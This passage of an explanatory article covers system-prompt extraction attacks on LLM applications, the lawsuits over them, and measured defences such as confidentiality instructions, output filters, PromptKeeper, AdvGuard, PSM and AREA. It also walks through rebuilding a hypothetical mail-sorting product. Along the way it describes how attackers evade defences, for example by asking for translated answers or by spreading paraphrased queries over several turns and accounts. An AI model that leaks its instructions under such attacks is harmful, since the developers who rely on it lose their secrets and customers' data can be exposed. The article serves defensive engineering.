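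The court never ruled on this. Another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in a separate case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). A third suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). On 15 October 2026, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the court that they had settled in principle (Manganis, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*, 2026). If they complete that settlement, the last of the three suits will also end without a verdict on whether extracting a prompt is theft of a trade secret.

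### Reasonable secrecy for a prompt that may leak

A company can follow OWASP's advice not to treat a prompt as a secret and still claim it as a trade secret, because it can plan for a leak while trying to prevent one. The mail sorter's company could remove the API key from the prompt, so that a leak does less damage, and also limit which employees see the prompt and forbid customers to extract it. Trade secret law requires only reasonable measures, and an owner doesn't automatically lose protection because a thief got past them.

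A company's public statements and actions matter more. A firm that publishes its prompt can't claim that text as a secret, and EmailGPT's operator would have had trouble claiming anything in its public GitHub repository. The Librarian's maker said that prompt content was not a secrecy boundary in its threat model. The company was describing its security, but a rival's lawyer could quote the statement as evidence that it made no effort to keep the prompt secret.

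High leak rates also help defendants. If well-known queries extract the substance of nearly nine in ten prompts, a court might find that a confidentiality instruction alone is not a reasonable measure, or that the prompt is readily ascertainable. Gershenson and Pope (2026), both practising lawyers, write in *Will AI Upend IP?* that AI is putting pressure on both requirements and that the Pathway case left both questions open.

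Legal protection could differ between parts of the same prompt. A customer can discover the mail sorter's three-day deadline rule with five ordinary emails, which looks like lawful reverse engineering. The exempt-sender list is harder to discover this way, so it is a better candidate for protection.

The company would also have to prove that a rival took or used the secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, which discusses xAI's dismissed claims against OpenAI over former employees, describes proof of use as one of the hardest questions in such cases. If a rival's filter also treats a deadline within three days as urgent, the rival may have copied the rule, worked it out from test emails, or come up with it independently.

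## What defences achieve, and how to build for a prompt that can be read

A company that wants to keep its prompt private for legal or commercial reasons can choose from several kinds of defence. The simplest adds one sentence to the prompt, while some of the strongest require access to the model's internal numbers. Many stop most extraction attempts in tests, but none guarantees secrecy, so the developer also has to decide what the prompt can safely contain.

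### Instructions not to disclose

Any developer can add a sentence telling the model to keep its instructions private, and doing so has little effect on ordinary answers. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, about 52 percent of the 1,064 leaking applications, or roughly 553, had such a sentence. Some of the 136 applications that didn't leak presumably had one too, so that figure alone doesn't show how well the sentence works. But even if all 136 had one, 553 of the 689 applications with the sentence leaked, which puts their leak rate at about 80 percent at least.

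Zheng and colleagues measured the effect in *Just Ask* by having their automated agent attack four models whose system prompts they knew. A plain instruction not to disclose the prompt reduced the similarity between the extracted and true prompts by 6.0 percent, and one that also described known types of attack reduced it by 18.4 percent. If these are relative changes, a similarity of 0.80 would fall to about 0.75 with the plain instruction and 0.65 with the longer one. Even a wrong guess can score fairly high on this measure, so the protection may be somewhat better than these reductions reflect.

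These results seem to contradict Das and colleagues, who found that an instruction cut extraction from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 to zero. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams defined success. Das and colleagues counted an extraction as successful only if its cosine similarity to the true prompt was at least 0.9, so an answer that scored 0.85 counted as a failed extraction. Zheng and colleagues compared similarity scores, so the same answer would have shown that most of the prompt's substance had leaked.

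The attackers also differed. Das and colleagues used three types of handwritten query, all designed to obtain the exact text. Zheng and colleagues used an agent that chose among 28 techniques based on earlier results. Half of those techniques were spread over several turns.

Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, show that the measured success rate of extraction attacks depends heavily on how success is defined. They gave GPT-5-mini 30 system prompts typical of real applications and attacked it with 59 queries from Raccoon, a public collection of extraction attempts. The attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when success meant a near-verbatim copy of the prompt, and 42 percent when another model judged whether the answer contained a paraphrase. A direct instruction not to disclose the prompt reduced these rates to 0 and 28 percent, so a developer who tested only for copies would have wrongly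 concluded that the instruction had solved the problem.

Some models follow such instructions well when the attacker doesn't adapt. Das and colleagues tested a "sandwich" of safety instructions before and after the prompt, and at most 1 percent of prompts leaked from the two GPT models, compared with 19 to 68 percent from Gemma-2. These results vary across attacks as expected, but their figures for a single instruction are suspiciously identical.

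A confidentiality instruction is worth adding because it takes almost no effort and stops some extraction attempts, but it doesn't justify leaving an API key in the prompt.

### Filtering the model's answers

An output filter compares each answer with the system prompt before anyone sees the answer. The developer needs only the answer's text and ordinary code, so a filter also works with a model rented from another company.

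Das and colleagues blocked any answer that contained the whole prompt or a long enough piece of it. Leak rates were then mostly below 5 percent, but one attack on Llama-3 extracted 32 percent of a collection of very short prompts.

Translation defeats filters that look for the prompt's wording in an answer, because it removes the matching words and the attacker can translate the answer back. Jawad and Brunel tested a filter that blocks any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, it reduced the attack success rate from 59 to 3 percent. When the same queries also asked for the answer in another language, 48 percent succeeded. Zhang and colleagues had already judged this kind of filter insufficient in their 2023 paper, *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*.

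A filter can also block useful answers. Suppose the mail sorter's prompt says that a phishing message "asks for a password or threatens to close an account". A customer should be able to read that the sorter flagged a message because it threatens to close an account, but the filter would block that reason for sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. The developer could allow longer matches, but that would let more of the prompt through.

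A filter that compares meanings instead of words can still miss a translated prompt. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) tested a filter that used cosine similarity. The underlying model was trained mostly on English text, so a French translation of an English prompt looked unrelated to the original.

### PromptKeeper's statistical test

PromptKeeper, the defence that Jiang and colleagues built, doesn't compare the texts at all. It uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. For an answer of n tokens r₁ to rₙ, given the system prompt p and the query q, it computes the average

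M = (1/n) Σ log P(rₜ | p, q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Before launch, the developer collects this number for two sets of answers. The model writes one set with the system prompt in place and the other without it, in response to unrelated questions. Call the resulting distributions g_with and g_without. For each new answer, PromptKeeper then calculates

Λ = g_with(M) / g_without(M)

A high Λ means the prompt appears to have influenced the answer, and PromptKeeper treats the answer as a leak if Λ reaches a cutoff c. The developer chooses c so that only a small share of answers written with the prompt, normally 5 percent, have a Λ below c.

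When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it discards the answer and has the model write another using a dummy prompt, which contains only general instructions. Refusing would be simpler, but a refusal can also leak information. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this on an assistant that drafts emails and has a secret limit of 100 words. An attacker had the assistant repeat guesses at the limit and was refused only when a guess was close to 100. Any filter that visibly blocks answers could have this weakness. In the mail sorter, such a filter might reveal the three-day deadline rule even if it never let the rule itself through.

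The results against extraction are good. For Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, these were the average similarities between the true prompt and what the attacker obtained:

| Defence | Extraction queries | Ordinary questions, with an inverter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Instruction not to disclose | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Similarity filter | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
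| Model without any system prompt | 73.2 | 83.0 |

The last row shows what an attacker scores when there is nothing to extract. Compared with that baseline, extraction queries revealed almost nothing under PromptKeeper, and ordinary questions revealed a little.

It is less clear how much PromptKeeper reduces a model's usefulness. Jiang and colleagues found that it preserved most of the model's adherence to its prompt. Yang and colleagues got much worse results on LeakBench, a benchmark they built from 50 real-world system prompts, with about 100 ordinary requests for each. A grading model scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 10. Three open models averaged between 4.0 and 5.6 with PromptKeeper, compared with 6.6 to 7.6 with a plain instruction. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to false alarms, which occur because real applications give more varied answers than PromptKeeper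 assumes.

The design of the test may contribute to this. The answers written with the prompt include ordinary, harmless ones, and the cutoff lets through only 5 percent of that set. If a product's normal answers resemble the set, PromptKeeper would replace about 95 percent of them with answers based on the dummy prompt. The mail sorter would then fail on most messages, because a model with only general instructions doesn't know the four labels.

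PromptKeeper also needs the probability of every token in the answer. A company that runs its own model has these probabilities, but many commercial services don't provide them. The two distributions are specific to one prompt, so a product that changes its prompt for each request would have to estimate them repeatedly. The mail sorter wouldn't have this problem because its prompt is hard-coded.

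### Screening the customer's queries

A developer can also try to stop an attack before it reaches the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a system that reads only the incoming queries and needs no access to the system prompt, the answers or the model.

AdvGuard examines each query in up to three stages. A small language model, trained on known attacks, estimates how likely the query is to be an extraction attempt and can block it. If the query passes, AdvGuard compares it with earlier ones from the same session and links it to the most similar one, provided the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request builds up a large group of linked queries. When a group has at least 30 members and its total similarity is unusually high, a neural network classifies the pattern of links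 as either an attack or a person editing a document.

In tests with one attack for every nine harmless queries, AdvGuard caught between 91 and 100 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of the harmless queries. It took about 33 milliseconds per query on average. The 3.4 percent rate was for school mathematics questions, and several other collections had no false alarms. At that rate, a customer who typed 30 harmless requests a day would have about one blocked. People who use the mail sorter also tend to make the same request every morning, and this repetition might look like an attack.

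Nayan and colleagues also ran two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, against AdvGuard. Without a defence, the attacks recovered the prompt as an intact passage in 74 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model. With AdvGuard, the rate was 1 to 9 percent. The attacks could respond to refusals, but they ran with their default settings and nobody had redesigned them to evade this detector. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could paraphrase queries more thoroughly or spread them across several accounts. They argue that this would require more queries, but that is a weak deterrent for a hard-coded prompt because the attacker only has to succeed once.

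Until enough related queries accumulate, the product depends on the first stage alone, which caught at least 95 percent of attacks in one experiment but only 69 percent in another. AdvGuard's tests also used only English queries. Its threat model excludes attacks that arrive only through documents or tools, so a hostile email could bypass it when the product summarises a mailbox.

*Proxy Barrier* proposes a simpler check in which another model is told to repeat the user's text word for word. If that model does anything else, the text probably contains an instruction that took control of it, and the product blocks the request. The paper claims an effectiveness of up to 98.8 percent. The check also needs no access to the main model, but it adds a model call to every request.

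### Optimising the wording of the defence

Most prompts use whatever instruction the developer happened to write. Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (PSM) searches for better wording automatically. Jawad and Brunel designed it for developers who rent a model, so it only needs to send the model text and read its answers.

PSM adds a short text, called a shield, to the end of the system prompt. An optimiser model writes five candidate shields, and the software tests each with 50 extraction queries and a set of ordinary requests. The optimiser then receives the ten best shields so far, with their scores, and writes five more. This cycle repeats up to ten times.

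The leakage score combines the results of all 50 attacks. Let Rₐ be the share of the prompt's words that attack a obtains in the original order, from 0 to 1. Then

L = (1/10) ln Σ exp(10 Rₐ)

The exponential gives most weight to the most successful attacks, so L stays close to the highest Rₐ. It exceeds that value by at most ln 50 / 10 ≈ 0.39, when all 50 attacks do equally well. A shield can therefore improve its score by weakening any of the stronger attacks, even if the strongest is unaffected.

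A shield that made the model refuse everything would have a low L, so PSM minimises

L + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U)

U compares the model's answers to ordinary requests with reference answers from GPT-4o. It is 1 if the answers are as close to the references with the shield as without it. If U falls below 0.9, the penalty quickly outweighs any reduction in leakage.

Jawad and Brunel then tested the finished shields with queries that the search had not used. On the 30 application-style prompts, these were the average success rates of the 59 Raccoon queries, counting paraphrases as leaks:

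| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| Decoy prompt before the real one | 39% | 41% | 32% |
| Direct instruction | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| PSM | 8% | 5% | 4% |

Asking for a translation made little difference against PSM, and these attacks succeeded 9, 6 and 3 percent of the time. PSM is a large improvement on a handwritten instruction, and its shield adds almost no overhead once the search has finished.

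But an average success rate of 5 percent over 59 queries means that about three queries per prompt succeed. If these successes are spread evenly, an attacker who tries the whole collection would extract most of the prompts, but if they are concentrated in a few prompts, the others are much safer. The averages don't show how the successes are distributed. Jawad and Brunel also didn't test conversations over several turns, and they warn that a shield may not work against types of attack missing from the search.

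The reported utility is between 99.7 and 114.8 percent. A defensive suffix is unlikely to make an application 15 percent better, so this measure is probably too crude to detect small losses. For the mail sorter, the company should count how many labels change on a set of real messages.

### Soft prompts and replacement prompts

The methods that protect best against copying give the model something other than readable instructions, such as a soft prompt. A model converts each token of text into a list of d numbers, called an embedding, and processes only these lists. A soft prompt consists of L such lists, where L is its length in tokens. Its numbers can take any values, whereas ordinary text can produce only the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary.

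Training software sets these numbers. It starts with some initial values, measures how far the model's behaviour is from what the developer wants, and works backwards through the model to calculate how each number should change. This requires access to the model's weights. The product then has to insert the numbers directly into the model, but most commercial services accept only text. The mail sorter's company rents its model, so it could use a soft prompt only if the provider supported it or if the company switched to an open model.

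*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the readable prompt with one that produces similar behaviour but makes no sense to a person. In one test, an unobfuscated prompt that made the model talk like a pirate leaked exactly in an average of 15.5 of 105 attempts and approximately in 27.25. In the paper's example of an attack on an obfuscated prompt, the attacker got a short role-play that didn't contain the important instructions.

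*ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a substitute that keeps the application working but is of little use to anyone who extracts it. In the 2025 preprint, this protected 94.7 percent of 264 combinations of model and prompt, leaving about 14 unprotected. The next-best defence protected 42.8 percent.

A substitute has to reproduce every rule in the original, including those that rarely apply. Training examples can easily miss some of them, and the LeakBench results suggest that this is a serious problem. AREA, the defence that Yang and colleagues built after their study of attention drift, avoids it by leaving the original prompt in place. It adds a confidentiality instruction and then a soft prompt, which it trains to minimise

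λₜLₜ + λ_bL_b + λᵤLᵤ

Lₜ is low when the model gives more attention to the confidentiality instruction than to the user's query as it generates the first word of the answer. L_b is low when the model responds to an extraction query with a fixed refusal sentence. Lᵤ measures how much the defence changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary questions. The three λ values are the weights on these terms. Training takes about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end graphics processor.

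LeakBench tests each model with 200 extraction queries. Yang and colleagues had a grading model score both the amount leaked and the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10, so the best defence has low leakage and high usefulness:

| Defence | Llama-2: leakage | Llama-2: usefulness | Llama-3.1: leakage | Llama-3.1: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 4.73 | 7.29 | 6.14 | 7.64 |
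| Four other wording-based defences | 5.37–6.08 | 7.11–7.63 | 5.63–7.09 | 7.13–7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 | 3.99 | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.14 | 4.34 | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.08 | 3.98 | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.57 | 6.53 | 1.40 | 7.13 |

SysVec encodes the system prompt as numbers that the product inserts into the model's middle layers. SysVec and prompt obfuscation leaked the least but greatly reduced the quality of ordinary answers. AREA leaked slightly more but preserved most of the quality, though its quality score was 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than with an instruction alone.

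The loss from replacing a prompt depends on what the prompt does. Yang and colleagues built three software agents and compared AREA with prompt obfuscation. Obfuscation worked well for an agent that mainly had to keep up a certain style, but it substantially harmed one with many complex rules, which is closer to the mail sorter. With AREA, all three agents worked about as well as they had without a defence. The agent software accepted only text, so they converted the trained soft prompts into ordinary tokens. A provider could therefore train a defence and give it to a developer as text, but the training still requires access to the model's weights.

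The researchers also attacked AREA with queries aimed at its mechanism, for example by distracting the model with long harmless passages. Average leakage scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. In a more persistent and more successful attack, a model revised its queries over 90 rounds while the researchers selected those whose answers came closest to the true prompt. Semantic similarity rose to about 0.67, roughly the average for a plain instruction on LeakBench.

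That test is a worst case, because a real attacker doesn't have the true prompt to compare with. Most of the leaks were paraphrases, which could still give a competitor the mail sorter's rules but probably not a working API key. Yang and colleagues call AREA a mitigation, not a complete solution.

### Rebuilding the mail sorter

The mail sorter's company could reasonably use PSM and a confidentiality instruction to make its prompt harder to copy. It should first remove anything that would cause serious harm if these defences failed. The changes below mostly use ordinary software. They also limit what a hostile email can do, because the part that reads mail can no longer act on it.

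1. **Move the key to the server.** The company stores a new API key where only its server code can read it, and cancels the old key once the updated version is running. The new key should permit only domain ratings and have a daily spending limit, in case someone breaks into the server.

2. **Take the lookup away from the model.** Server code looks up every domain in an incoming email and gives the model the ratings, so the tool description also disappears from the context. The code can calculate whether a domain is less than 30 days old and tell the model only that it is "new". The prompt then doesn't contain the exact threshold. This step costs some unnecessary lookups, because the model no longer chooses which domains to check.

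3. **Move the exempt senders to a database.** Each customer gets their own list, and the model never sees it. After the model has chosen a label, code checks whether the domain's owner authorised the message. If so, and the sender is on the customer's list, the code changes "spam" to "normal". It never changes "phishing". This solves the original complaint about payroll notices landing in the spam folder without letting a message from a hacked payroll account skip the phishing check. Some genuine notices may now get a false phishing label, which the company has to weigh against the added safety.

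4. **Check permissions in code.** When a customer asks for a summary, the server determines the mailbox from the customer's login. It ignores any account name in the request or the model's output. If only paying customers can get summaries, the server checks the subscription before it calls the model.

5. **Fetch customer data only for the task that needs it.** A sorting call contains one email and its domain ratings. For a summary, the server selects the messages the customer asked about and sends each to the model in a separate call, so that a hostile email has no other mail to expose.

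6. **Use separate prompts for sorting and summarising.** The original product sends the sorting rules with every summary request, although the model doesn't need them to write a summary. In the rebuilt version, the summary prompt contains a few lines about length and tone. A customer who extracts it through the free-text summary learns almost nothing.

7. **Check every answer against a fixed schema.** A schema is a description of which fields an answer must have and which values they may contain. The sorting model now returns one of four labels and one of 12 reason codes, such as a code for "asks for a password". If it returns anything else, the server tries once more and then holds the email for review. It must not treat a broken answer as "normal", because a fraudster could then get through by confusing the model.

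8. **Build the customer's page from approved fields only.** The server takes the label and looks up the sentence that belongs to the reason code. For a summary, it takes the text and displays it without links or images. It doesn't forward the model's full response and try to delete the sensitive parts, since a new internal field would then be visible until somebody remembered to exclude it. The server log can keep the rest, provided that customers can't read it.

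The fixed reasons make the product less helpful in unusual cases. A customer might prefer to read that an invoice names the wrong bank than that it has "suspicious payment details". In return, the reason field can no longer carry arbitrary text. A label and a reason code have 4 × 12 = 48 combinations, which is log₂ 48 ≈ 5.6 bits per email. If the new sorting prompt has 250 words, it has about 1,500 characters, or 1,500 bits at the earlier estimate of 1 bit per character. Copying it through this channel would take at least 269 emails, and probably many more. In the original design, a customer might have obtained all 400 words of the prompt from a single summary.

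### What a full leak would still reveal

Suppose someone nevertheless extracts both prompts completely, perhaps with help from a former employee. The reader would learn this:

| Content | Where it is after the rebuild | What the leak reveals |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Server storage | Nothing |
| Exempt senders | Customer's database record | Nothing |
| Subscription and mailbox access | Server code | Nothing |
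| Domain lookup | Server code | That the product checks domains and treats new ones as suspicious |
| Phishing criteria | Sorting prompt | The signs the model looks for, but not the 30-day threshold |
| Rule for urgent mail | Sorting prompt | The three-day deadline |
| Labels and reason codes | Sorting prompt | The complete list, much of which customers can see anyway |
| Summary instructions | Summary prompt | The preferred length and tone |

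The leak could still help a fraudster, who can leave out the avoidable signs of phishing once they know the criteria. A patient customer could also discover the 30-day threshold by testing domains of different ages. The company could move more checks into code, but it needs the language model for some judgments, such as whether a message sounds threatening. It should therefore combine the model's label with other evidence, such as the sender verification and domain ratings, so that a fraudster who has read the prompt still has other checks to pass.

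A competitor could also copy the remaining rules and their wording. The rebuild doesn't prevent that, and no hiding method is certain to. The company can reduce the risk with PSM and the secrecy measures that would support a trade secret claim. It could also invest in things a prompt doesn't contain, such as a large set of correctly labelled emails for testing changes.

None of these changes makes the labels reliable. A hostile email may still cause the model to label a fraud "normal", so the company has to test for that separately.

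### Imagine publishing the prompt

Before each release, a product team can print all the fixed text the model receives, including tool descriptions and sample messages, and imagine that it has appeared on a public forum. For each line, the team writes down what a stranger could do only after reading it.

If a line of the prompt would let someone spend the company's money, read another customer's data or get around a limit, the team moves the secret or the check into code. If it would mainly help a competitor, the team can keep it in the prompt and decide how much effort to put into hiding it. If it would only embarrass the company, the team can usually rewrite it.

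In the original mail sorter, the API key and the exempt-sender list would fail the test. The three-day rule could stay, since customers can discover it with a few test emails. Revealing a note that one exempt sender is an investor would break nothing technically, but the team would probably want to delete the note.

The answers also have to be specific enough for the team to know what to fix. "Attackers would understand our system" is too vague, but the team can trace "a customer could request another customer's mailbox" to a missing check on the server. If the team can't agree whether a line is harmful, they can give it to a tester and see what the tester can do with it.

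The team should repeat the test whenever the prompt changes, even by one line, because a small edit can add confidential data. For example, when a customer complains about a mislabelled invoice, the quickest fix will be to add the sender's name to the prompt.
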